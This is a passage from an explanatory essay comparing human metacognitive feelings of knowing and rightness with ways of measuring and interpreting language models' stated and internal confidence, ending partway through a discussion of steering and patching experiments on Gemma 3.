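An obvious explanation for the feeling of knowing is that an internal monitor detects that the answer is in memory, independently of any attempt to retrieve it. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this to a computer that checks a directory for a file's name without opening the file. Such a monitor would explain why people who can't recall an answer still predict, better than chance, whether they will recognize it later.

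In his accessibility account, Koriat argues that the feeling of knowing comes from the memory search itself, not from a separate monitor. The search turns up fragments, such as a first letter, a related name or the occasion on which the person heard the answer. The more fragments turn up, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling. It is usually a good guide because well-learned things tend to yield many fragments, most of them correct. But people often cannot tell the correct fragments from the wrong ones, so a search that goes astray produces a misleading feeling. Koriat criticizes earlier experiments for overlooking this. If a participant correctly named Andorra as the tiny principality between France and Spain, the experimenter would move on to the next question. If the participant said Liechtenstein, the experimenter would ask about their feeling of knowing, as though the participant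 could tell that the answer was wrong.

The feeling can also come from the question alone. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, had people practise arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, they had less than a second to decide whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. Reder and Ritter varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts, so that they could separate knowing the answer from being familiar with the numbers. Familiarity with the numbers predicted the feeling of knowing better than knowing the answer did. Someone who has often seen 23 and 27 in other problems may therefore feel that they know 23 × 27 without having learned the product.

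Seeing a question's words beforehand can also make people feel that they know the answer. *Why Students Think They Understand*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes an experiment in which Reder showed people some of the key words from trivia questions, such as "golf" and "par". When a later question contained those words, people tended to say they knew the answer whether or not they could give it. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) puts the two explanations in sequence. A familiar question produces a feeling of knowing early on. If the question is familiar enough to keep the person searching, the fragments they recall affect the feeling later.

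The best-documented cause of the feeling of rightness is fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. People tend to solve easy problems both quickly and correctly, so a correlation between speed and confidence doesn't show that ease causes the feeling. To test whether it does, Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber showed participants a problem, such as an anagram, and varied the delay before a proposed solution appeared. Participants then judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted more solutions, including wrong ones, when the delay was 50 milliseconds than when it was 150 or 300.

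Stewart and colleagues checked whether people simply notice how long they take to respond. In half of the trials they slowed down the computer mouse, which added about three seconds between having an answer and clicking on it. The average rating was 5.10 with the slow mouse and 5.12 with the normal one. The ratings seem to depend on how easily the answer comes to mind, rather than how quickly the person can act on it. Ease of reading, however, has little influence on them. In a book chapter also called *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) report that problems in a hard-to-read typeface seem no more difficult to people than the same problems in a clear one.

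### How ease creates an illusion of correctness

Ease is a useful cue that an answer is right as long as easy answers are mostly right. In the bat-and-ball problem, however, the wrong answer comes easily, because reaching it only takes subtracting 100 from 110. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) suggests that biased answers feel strongly right because people generate them so easily.

Other cues mislead people in a similar way. People judge the anagram HIWEN to be easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, but it is harder to solve. They are also more confident when they reason about familiar subjects, even though their existing beliefs can distract them from the logic. Ackerman and Thompson's chapter describes a shortcut for syllogisms that is based only on words like "all" and "some" rather than on logic. When a conclusion fit the shortcut, people reached it faster, felt more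 strongly that it was right and rethought it less, whether or not it was valid. On some difficult problems, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

The illusion is often incomplete. In the base-rate problems from the 2011 experiments, participants read a description of a person and statistics about the groups the person might belong to. They gave their first answers lower ratings when the description and the statistics favoured different groups than when they favoured the same one. People also tend to have a stronger feeling of error after a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem than after a right one. Ackerman and Thompson point out that participants in the bat-and-ball experiments could not change their answers, so nobody knows whether the feeling of error would have made them think again.

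This complicates the first part of the confidence role, which requires that clues in favour of an answer raise confidence in it. Human confidence responds to such clues, but it also responds to irrelevant features, such as pronounceable letters and a delay of a tenth of a second, so people fit the everyday theory of confidence only approximately. A language model whose confidence depends partly on irrelevant features of a question would resemble people in that respect, and it would be unfair to hold the model to a stricter standard. The features that affect confidence could still differ a good deal between the two.

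### Whether confidence reads out the signal behind the answer

Neuroscientists have approached the same subject through simple perceptual decisions, which they can describe mathematically. On a first-order account, confidence reads out the same signal that selected the answer. Suppose someone judges whether dots on a screen are drifting right or left. Call the true direction $d$, which is +1 for right and −1 for left with equal probability. The person's brain receives a noisy signal $X$, which averages $d$ and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The person answers "right" if $X$ is above zero and "left" if it is below. The probability that the answer is correct is then

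$$P(\text{correct}\mid X)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2|X|/\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a signal of 0.5 gives 73% confidence and a signal of 1.5 gives 95%. The sign of the signal determines the answer, and its distance from zero determines the confidence.

Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen found support for this kind of account in 2009. They trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots and, on some trials, offered a third option that guaranteed a small reward. The monkeys chose this option more often when the motion was hard to see, and they judged direction more accurately when they declined it than when it wasn't offered. Neurons whose activity built up in favour of one direction tended to have intermediate activity when a monkey chose the guaranteed reward. The same neurons therefore carried information about both the choice and its certainty.

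Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported a related result in rats in 2008. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours, went to one side or the other depending on which was stronger, and waited for a reward. While they waited, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired at rates that partly predicted whether the choice had been correct. The rats also gave up waiting more often after choices that were likely to be wrong. Kepecs and colleagues could explain this pattern by how far the perceived odour was from the boundary between the two categories, without a separate process that checks the choice.

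In experiments with rapid choices, which go back to the 1960s, people who press the wrong key often correct themselves immediately without anyone telling them. At that moment they consider their first answer more likely wrong than right. The equation above can't account for this because it never puts confidence below 50%. A signal near zero makes the answer a guess, and a signal on the other side of zero would have produced the other answer. Confidence must therefore depend on more than the signal at the moment of choice.

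Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed a second-order account in 2017, in which confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. The brain has one signal for choosing and another for evaluating, and it treats its own choice as a further piece of evidence. The two signals may share some of their noise. In the simplest case they share none, and the odds that an answer $a$ is correct are

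$$\frac{P(d=a\mid Y,a)}{P(d\neq a\mid Y,a)}=\frac{P(a\mid d=a)}{P(a\mid d\neq a)}\times\frac{p(Y\mid d=a)}{p(Y\mid d\neq a)}$$

where $Y$ is the evaluating signal. As an invented example, let both signals have a standard deviation of 1. Choices are then right 84% of the time, so the fact that the person answered "right" gives odds of 84 to 16, or about 5.3, that the dots were moving right. If the evaluating signal is −1.5, which points to the left, it multiplies these odds by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. The result is odds of about 0.26, which is a confidence of 21%. The person has answered "right" and now believes that this was probably a mistake.

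People can recognize their own errors, which favours the second-order account over a first-order account in which confidence depends only on the evidence used to make the choice. An intermediate account could also explain this. Evidence that was still on its way through the brain when the person pressed the key could arrive a moment later and reverse the verdict, so confidence would come from the same signal, processed for longer. A 2015 study by Fleming and colleagues makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They used magnetic pulses to disturb a brain area that prepares movements, and this changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy. That result makes sense if the brain uses information about its own action when it evaluates a choice.

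Neither account fits the feeling of rightness exactly. Ease of processing is information about how a person reached an answer, so it isn't simply the strength of the evidence for that answer. But Koriat thinks the feeling of knowing depends on the by-products of retrieval and goes wrong when retrieval does, which makes it far from an independent check. A brain could well use a first-order signal for a quick sense of rightness and a second-order evaluation for final confidence. A person would then be in a somewhat different state when saying "this feels right" immediately than when saying it after a minute of thought.

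### What kind of state the feeling is

Philosophers use the term "epistemic feelings" for states such as the feeling of knowing and the feeling of rightness. Santiago Arango-Muñoz's *The Nature of Epistemic Feelings* (2014) compares three accounts of what causes these feelings and defends one of them.

On the doxastic account, epistemic feelings come from beliefs. Someone who believes they know a lot about films may conclude that they probably know who directed a particular one. Such beliefs clearly have some influence. Koriat (1995) gives the example of a person who judges their chances from the belief that they know very little about South Africa. But people often feel that an answer is right without any belief that would support the feeling, and it can persist when they believe the opposite. Somebody who has learned the trick in the bat-and-ball problem may still be tempted to answer 10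 cents. The account also has difficulty with rats and monkeys, which presumably have no beliefs about how good their memory is.

The mental-scanner account instead supposes that a mechanism detects a person's own mental states directly, much as the eyes detect objects. Koriat's internal monitor is a version of it. The main problem for this account is Reder and Ritter's result. If people had a scanner that found answers in memory, its reading should depend on whether the answer was there, not on whether the numbers in the question looked familiar.

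The heuristic account attributes epistemic feelings to processes that respond to cues such as speed and familiarity. The person doesn't need beliefs about these cues or even to notice them. This explains why the feeling is usually helpful, why it fails in predictable ways and why people can't say where it came from. It is the best general account of the three, but it can still give beliefs some role. Ackerman and Thompson mention recent work on how implicit cues and explicit beliefs about confidence affect each other.

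If the heuristic account is right, "this feels right" reports a state that the brain has inferred from cues, not a direct view of whether the answer is stored in memory. People would then be estimating what they know, and wouldn't differ from language models in this respect.

### Whether the feeling does any work

People rethink an answer less when it feels strongly right, but that doesn't prove that the feeling stops them. The ease of producing an answer could cause both the feeling and the decision to move on, without the feeling influencing the decision. Testing this requires changing the feeling without changing how easily the answer comes.

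Wang and Thompson tried to change how right an answer felt by using anchors, which are arbitrary numbers that influence later estimates. In their first experiment, 64 participants solved 32 syllogisms. After each one, they judged whether their chance of solving it on a second try was higher or lower than a percentage picked at random from 10, 20, 80 and 90. Then they rated how right their answer felt and said whether they would like to try the problem again. Because they saw the number only after answering, it could not have affected how easily the answer came.

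High anchor numbers raised the average rating from 81.6 to 83.8 out of 100 but had no detectable effect on which problems people wanted to retry. Problem difficulty affected both. People could check the easier syllogisms by imagining a single situation, while the harder ones required them to consider at least two. Participants took about 14.5 seconds each on the easier problems, rated their answers 84.9, and wanted to retry 18% of the problems. On the harder problems, they took about 16.7 seconds each, rated their answers 80.5, and wanted to retry 23%. Wang and Thompson conclude that ease probably drives the choice to retry. They suggest that the anchor may have changed only people's judgment of their experience, not the experience itself.

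This is a plausible reading, but the anchor shifted the ratings by only 2.2 points. Difficulty shifted them by 4.4 points and the share of retries by 5 percentage points, so if the feeling alone caused the retries, the anchor should have shifted that share by about 2.5 percentage points. An experiment of this size would often miss such a difference. Wang and Thompson also mention that people wanted to retry so few problems that an effect might have been hard to see. In a 2018 memory experiment by Chunliang Yang and colleagues, by contrast, high anchors made people more confident that they would remember pairs of words, and they then chose to restudy fewer of them.

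A theory can also explain second thoughts without mentioning feelings. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, Wim De Neys suggests that people start to deliberate when two competing intuitions are about equally strong. A brain could register that the two are close in strength without the person feeling anything. To fill the behavioural part of the confidence role, a state only has to depend on support for the answer and make people check more or less. If ease of processing has that effect and the conscious feeling is a side effect, then the functional state that people share with a hypothetical unfeeling reasoner is the one driven by ease. Anchors can't settle whether the felt quality is something more, which is the qualia objection again.

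Wang and Thompson's suggestion matters for measurement even if the feeling has effects of its own. A number someone happened to see a moment earlier can change their confidence rating without changing the state that guides their behaviour. A person's report therefore depends partly on that state and partly on how the person turns the state into a number.

### Comparing the confidence of two people

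Two people can both be sure of an answer but express it differently. One may give 7 out of 10 to any reasonably good answer, while another may save that rating for answers they would bet on. Joaquín Ais and colleagues reported in 2016 that each person spreads their confidence ratings over a scale in a characteristic way, which stays similar across perceptual tasks. Ackerman and Thompson describe a similar consistency in reasoning, where people who are confident, or overconfident, on one task tend to be so on others. How well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones is less consistent. Men also express more confidence than women about mathematics problems, even when they do equally well.

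If Ana says "90%" and Ben says "70%", Ana isn't necessarily surer. One can test whether each person checks less and bets more on the answers they rate higher. If both do, they have the same kind of state and use different scales. It is harder to compare how strong that state is in each of them. Bets would give a shared measure, but Ben may bet less because he dislikes risk.

People who work together solve part of this problem by talking. In 2010 Bahador Bahrami and colleagues had pairs of people look for a faint target in one of two displays. Each person decided alone, and if they disagreed they discussed it and made a joint decision. The results fitted a model in which partners share how confident they are. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure how sensitive each person is to the target, the model gives the pair a sensitivity of

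$$s_{\text{pair}}=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two partners who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together, more than either could alone. If one has 1 and the other only 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92, so the better partner would do better by ignoring the other. In the model, each person's confidence is relative to their own ability. A partner with poor eyesight can feel as sure as one with good eyesight, and their discussion doesn't fully correct for the difference in eyesight.

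Dan Bang and colleagues found in 2017 that partners also adjust their confidence scales to each other. Each partner gave an answer and a confidence rating, and the pair went with the answer rated higher. Their average ratings became more similar than when they worked alone. This matching helps if the two are about equally good at the task, because neither dominates merely by using bigger numbers. If one is much better, matching hides the difference and the pair does worse. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, by Shea, Boldt and colleagues, argues that sharing confidence in this way helps people control what they do as a group.

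How people express their confidence depends on who they are talking to. With the same level of support for an answer, a person may say "fairly sure" to a cautious partner and "certain" to a bold one. A language model that uses "highly confident" more freely than most people could still be reporting the same kind of state, provided that its other ratings and its behaviour are consistent.

### Being right about a feeling and wrong about its causes

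People readily explain why they are sure, but the explanation may be false. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, people mentioned qualities such as the knit. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect.

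Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually have no direct access to the processes that produce their judgments. People instead explain a judgment by finding a cause that seems plausible, which an outside observer could do just as well. Their conclusion may be too strong as a general claim, since people can often report the steps of a long calculation correctly. But it fits the research on fluency. Someone who accepts an anagram's solution because it appeared after 50 milliseconds won't give the timing as a reason.

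The shoppers were mistaken about why they preferred the stockings on the right, but they did prefer them. Similarly, a person who says "this feels right" may have that feeling even if the reason they add, such as "because I remember seeing Fincher's name on the poster", is invented. A language model's report that it is confident and its explanation of why also need separate tests, because the report could be true even if the explanation is false.

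In practice the two are harder to keep apart, because an invented reason can affect a person's later attitudes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly altered some of people's answers to a political survey, then showed them the answers as their own. Participants failed to correct about half of the altered answers. Their attitudes later shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was larger among people who had been asked to explain those answers.

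## Stated confidence compared with internal measures of uncertainty

Psychologists cannot directly measure how sure a person is and compare that with the person's own rating. Researchers who study a language model can calculate probabilities from the model and compare them with its stated confidence. If the stated confidence is 95% and the probabilities suggest 60%, whether the mismatch shows that the statement is false depends on what the probabilities measure.

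If a user asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?", the model might output "It's Canberra", which is correct, and state that it is 95% confident. There are at least five ways to calculate an internal measure of uncertainty for this answer.

### Probabilities of words

The simplest measure is the answer-token probability, which suits multiple-choice questions. The model sees lettered options and outputs one letter. Researchers take the raw scores for the $K$ option letters and convert them into probabilities with the formula for next-token probabilities, at a temperature of 1, ignoring every other token:

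$$P(\text{option }k)=\frac{e^{x_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{x_j}}$$

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on this measure if they saw the options before choosing. The researchers would not expect good calibration without visible options, because a model would split the probability of a single answer between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

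Most answers have more than one token. The probability of a whole sequence $s$ of $n$ tokens, given the question $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated after the tokens before it:

$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})$$

Suppose the model begins its answer with "It" 30% of the time, always continues with "'s", and then outputs "Canberra" two times out of three. The probability of "It's Canberra" is 0.3 × 1 × 0.67, or 20%. Every extra token can only lower the product, so long answers look uncertain just because they are long. The usual remedy is the length-normalised sequence probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

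$$P(s\mid x)^{1/n}$$

For "It's Canberra" this gives $0.2^{1/3}$, or 58%. But if the model answers with "Canberra" alone 30% of the time, and that word is a single token, its length-normalised probability is still 30%. The longer wording of the same answer scores almost twice as high, mainly because "'s" was certain to follow "It". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark in *Semantic Uncertainty* that length normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

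Both sequence measures mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that could output either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". The two sentences may be equally likely, but they give the same answer, so uncertainty about which one the model will output doesn't make the answer less reliable.

### Probabilities of answers

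To set wording aside, researchers can sample several answers to the same question and group them by meaning. The simplest summary is agreement, the share of samples that give a particular answer. If $m_c$ of the $M$ samples have meaning $c$, then

$$\text{agreement}(c)=\frac{m_c}{M}$$

Agreement ignores how the remaining samples are distributed. An answer with 60% agreement might have one serious rival or a dozen unlikely ones. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, takes the whole distribution into account. It starts by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that share a meaning:

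$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x)$$

and then calculates the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the meanings:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is zero if all of a model's answers mean the same thing, and rises as the answers spread over more meanings. In one of Kuhn and colleagues' examples, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (50%), "It's Paris" (40%) or "London" (10%). Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is about the city.

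Another language model usually groups the answers, putting two together if, given the question, each implies the other. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the automatic judgments were right in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure in which a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers and wrongly classified the model as uncertain.

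Semantic entropy was nevertheless the best of the measures that Farquhar and colleagues compared. With ten samples per question, its average AUROC across 30 combinations of models and tasks was 0.790, against 0.691 for the entropy of the word sequences. A simplified "discrete" version, which replaces $P(c\mid x)$ with the share of samples in each group, performed about as well.

The fifth measure, P(True), comes from Kadavath and colleagues. They show the model a question $x$ and a proposed answer $a$, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True":

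$$P(\text{True})=P(\text{“True”}\mid x,\,a,\,\text{“Is the proposed answer true or false?”})$$

The proposed answer usually comes from the model itself, but nothing in the setup lets the model tell its own answer from someone else's. Models tended to rate their own answers too generously, and they did better when the prompt also showed several other answers they had produced. P(True) resembles the second-order account of human confidence more than the other measures do, because the model evaluates an answer that already exists. Its AUROC was 0.698 in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, though it seemed to improve in larger models.

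### Six numbers for one answer

Suppose that researchers now sample ten answers to the question about Australia. Six mean Canberra: three read "Canberra", two "It's Canberra" and one "The capital is Canberra". Three mean Sydney (two "Sydney" and one "It's Sydney"), and one is "Melbourne". The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Three equally common meanings would give 1.10. If the researchers had counted each wording as a separate answer, they would have got 1.70, and the difference comes entirely from phrasing. If P(True) happened to be 85%, the results for "It's Canberra" would be:

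| Measure | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 20% | this exact wording |
| Length-normalised probability | 58% | the average token in this wording |
| Agreement | 60% | the share of samples that mean Canberra |
| Semantic entropy | 0.90 nats | the spread of all ten samples over meanings |
| P(True) | 85% | an evaluation of the answer once it is there |
| Stated confidence | 95% | the number in the model's output |

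The model's confidence has no single value here, and the measures don't all describe the same thing. Semantic entropy is a property of the question, so it would still be 0.90 if the model had told the user "Sydney", whereas agreement depends on the answer given and would fall from 60% to 30%.

The gap between 60% and 95% is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model gave an answer meaning Canberra 95% of the time, a set of ten samples would include six or fewer such answers only about one time in a thousand. But the 60% is a rough figure, because with only ten samples the true share could easily be 45% or 75%.

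### Thirty models and their own probabilities

The largest recent comparison suggests that gaps like this are common. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) covers 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In eight tasks with fixed options, from judging grammar to general knowledge, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the rating with the answer-token probability of the chosen option. For two tasks with free-form answers, they used semantic entropy as the internal measure.

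Across individual questions in the eight tasks, the correlation between the rating and the probability averaged only 0.135. At that level, each accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The link between how fast students answered syllogisms and how right their answers felt was about as weak.

When Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings and probabilities for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. Most of that came from pooling base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions and answer users, as chatbots do. The instruction-tuned models had higher ratings and higher probabilities, so combining the two groups raised the overall correlation. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models alone.

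The last figure is based on averages for whole tasks, so it doesn't mean that instruction tuning removes the connection. For individual questions, the mean correlation was 0.17 for instruction-tuned models and 0.12 for base models, a difference that could be due to chance. Instruction tuning more clearly affected the ratings themselves, making them higher and less well calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to scores bunching together. Smaller base models mostly rated their answers 8 or 10, while in larger instruction-tuned models the probabilities themselves were often close to 1. If a model rates nearly every answer 9, its ratings can't track differences between answers, even if its internal uncertainty varies. The researchers call stated confidence a "lossy channel" because many different internal states produce the same number. People also lose information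 this way when they give most of their answers the same rating.

Their data partly support this. Models with more varied ratings tended to have higher correlations. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base models, the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.23 in version 2.5 to 0.71 in version 3, and the average correlation for the family fell from 0.34 to 0.22. But models with more varied ratings also tended to have larger gaps between the ratings and the probabilities.

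Bunching can hide a real connection, but the correlation would also be weak if there were hardly any connection. An experiment with irrelevant remarks gives some reason to doubt the connection. Before the question, the researchers inserted praise ("You are a genius"), insults, or nonsense about discussing philosophy with a toaster. All three kinds of remark raised the stated ratings and weakened their correlation with the probabilities. Instructing the models to base their ratings on their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. So remarks irrelevant to the answer affect the models' ratings, much as seeing an arbitrary number affects people's ratings.

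In one task, models had to pick the funniest misspelling of a famous name, such as "the polling stones" for the Rolling Stones. They did poorly, yet their ratings and probabilities were strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have reflected how familiar the spellings were. If so, the models closely resemble the people who felt they knew the answer to 23 × 27 because they had seen the numbers before. The result also shows that two measures can be correlated without either being a good guide to the right answer.

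All 30 models are small by the standards of late 2026, and they stated their confidence along with their answers. Zhang and colleagues note that asking the models for their confidence in a separate step afterwards might give different results.

### How the prompt changes the comparison

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better measure. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated, while Shiyu Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions. Some of the conflict may come from the text that precedes the answer when researchers measure its probability.

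Kim and Kang tested this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (May 2026), using all 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. Each model gave its best guess and stated the probability that it was right. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness mark fixed, and calculated the answer's length-normalised probability twice, once after a bare question and once after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

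The average token probability was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC of stated confidence was necessarily 0.70 both times. Stated confidence therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. The change of prompt also reversed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. The difference in ECE between the two measures averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and the change of prompt shifted it by 0.287 on average.

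Most of the shift came from the instruction. When Kim and Kang moved the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply, little changed. When they told the model to give only a short guess, without mentioning confidence, stated confidence lost its advantage in AUROC. A likely reason is that a chatbot given a bare question may well start a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability even if there is no doubt about the fact. Kim and Kang don't attribute the shift to any single feature of the prompt, but one of their results fits this explanation. When the models chose a lettered option, which leaves no room for rephrasing, AUROC shifted by only 0.04 on average, and which measure scored better never changed.

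Stated confidence was sensitive to wording too. The researchers inserted the answers themselves and had the models output only a probability. When they replaced one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form, stated confidence rose 11 percentage points. Stated confidence in the standard form was only about 6 points higher than in a plausible wrong answer from another model.

Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt gives a neutral reading of token probability. When a model rates its own answer, they recommend taking the reading with the prompt that produced the answer. This is sensible for comparing measures, but the reading then applies only to one answer in one conversation and doesn't give a general degree of belief that, for example, Canberra is the capital of Australia.

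Lettered options remove the problem of wording, but neither token probability nor stated confidence is consistently better calibrated on them. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) compared the two measures in seven multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Answer-token probability was better calibrated for the small open model InternVL2.5-4B on school science questions, with an ECE of 0.009, compared with 0.076 for stated confidence. For GPT-4o-mini on a harder set called MMStar, stated confidence was better, with an ECE of 0.191, compared with 0.437 for token probability.

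Even in the second case, stated confidence was not better in every respect, since its AUROC of 0.62 was slightly below token probability's 0.66. For InternVL2.5-4B on university-level questions, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.32 for token probability. The 0.32 means that the model tended to give higher probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Dang and colleagues conclude that neither measure is reliable at every level of difficulty.

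The researchers call token probability "instinct" and stated confidence "reflection", which suggests a comparison with a person's quick feeling of rightness and later, considered confidence. But they obtained both measures from a single run of the model, and a difference between the two doesn't show that the model produced the second by reflecting on the first.

### What a mismatch proves

An internal measure can differ from stated confidence even when the stated confidence is accurate. Suppose a user asks a model to name a film by David Fincher. In ten samples it outputs *Fight Club* four times, *Seven* three times and *Zodiac* three times. The semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than in the Canberra example, and agreement on *Fight Club* is only 40%. But all ten answers are correct, so the model would be right to state 99% confidence in any of them. Its answers vary because the question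 has many correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish this kind of uncertainty, which more knowledge would not reduce, from uncertainty due to ignorance, but semantic entropy combines the two.

A match between stated confidence and these measures does not prove that the answer is correct. A model that had picked up a common misconception might name Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten and state 100% confidence. Agreement would be 100% and semantic entropy zero, so both would match the stated confidence even though the answer was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to errors that vary from one sample to the next.

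In both cases the internal measure accurately describes how the model's outputs are distributed. It fails only as a measure of how sure the model is that an answer is true. Zhang and colleagues note the same limit in their own comparison and do not treat token probability as the model's true uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that training models with human feedback made their token probabilities look poorly calibrated, and that a simple temperature adjustment largely corrected this without changing the model.

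Keeling and Street point out that stated confidence, agreement and token probability all depend on the same output probabilities, so the same settings can distort all three. A match between them is therefore weaker evidence than a match between independent measures. Keeling and Street also suggest that asking for stated confidence many times is a fairer way to treat it. If a model's replies cluster between 93% and 97%, then 95% is at least a stable feature of the model rather than one unlucky draw.

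The 95% for Canberra could be stable in this way and still differ from the 60% agreement. On the second-order account, a person's confidence can also differ from the signal that produced the answer. For example, someone may occasionally blurt out "Sydney" and still recognize "Canberra" as right when they hear it. The model's 95% might likewise come from evaluating the finished answer, which would explain why P(True) was closer to the 95% than agreement was. But the mismatch fits equally well with the possibility that the model is only reproducing a pattern from its training text.

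A mismatch between stated confidence and an internal measure counts against the claim that stated confidence reports that measure. Zhang and colleagues' result is good evidence that, in the models they studied, the rating did not accurately report the answer-token probability. The rating may still have reported some other state, possibly one in the activations, which none of the five measures reads directly and where probes have found information about correctness.

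Showing that a model's "I am 95% confident" is a false report requires identifying the state that plays the role of confidence in the model and showing that it was lower than the words implied. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that stated confidence mixes two questions: whether the model has information about its own uncertainty, and whether its words convey that information accurately. A gap between stated confidence and an internal measure doesn't show which of these failed. If the model looked up answers it had rated at 95% as often as answers it had rated at 50%, with the same opportunity and the same effort required, that behaviour would be stronger evidence against its statement than a semantic entropy of 0.90.

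## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

A chatbot that answers "Canberra" and then states its confidence as 95% could have arrived at that number in two ways. Under the on-demand hypothesis, the model doesn't represent its confidence until the user asks for it, and then works out a rating from the question and the answer. Under the retrieval hypothesis, the model represents its confidence as it finishes processing the answer, whether or not anyone will ask, and later retrieves that representation to produce the rating.

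What information the rating carries is a separate question. The rating could be based on the token probabilities that selected the answer, as in a first-order account of human confidence, or on a separate evaluation of the finished answer, as in a second-order account. Either is compatible with either hypothesis about timing. For example, a model could store token probabilities for later use, or evaluate an answer from scratch on request.

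A person's feeling of rightness arrives with the answer, before anybody asks about it. If the on-demand hypothesis is true, a model's "high confidence" instead describes a state that didn't exist until the user asked how confident it was.

### From the answer to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues tested the two hypotheses about timing mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The model had answered each trivia question in an earlier run. The researchers then gave it a prompt containing the question, its own answer, a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten ratings, and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The next token the model produced was the start of its rating.

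Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later instructions about ratings. If these activations contain something that determines the rating, the model must have formed it before the request. However, the prompt opens by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, so a request to judge that answer may be predictable. The experiments can therefore show that confidence forms before an explicit request, but not that it forms when no request is likely.

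The researchers first steered the model with a vector that contrasted 25 answers rated "Almost certain" with 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector couldn't simply encode whether an answer was right. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break, which served as a control, or at the first token of the answer. It also worked at the last token of the answer, but a change there might alter the model's representation of the answer itself.

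The researchers used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to restore a lost rating. They took 200 highly rated answers and replaced their tokens with averages from other answers, which lowered the ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the control token recovered none. At the final colon, it recovered nearly all of the lost confidence in the later layers, which was inevitable because the model converts the activations there directly into the rating. The 24% recovery is modest, and Kumaran and colleagues regard retrieval as the main route to the rating but not the only one.

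In the noising experiment they did the reverse, leaving the answer intact and replacing the activations at one position with an average over high-rated and low-rated answers. Doing this at the line break disrupted some of the ratings, with the largest effect in layer 25. Doing it at the control token again made no difference.

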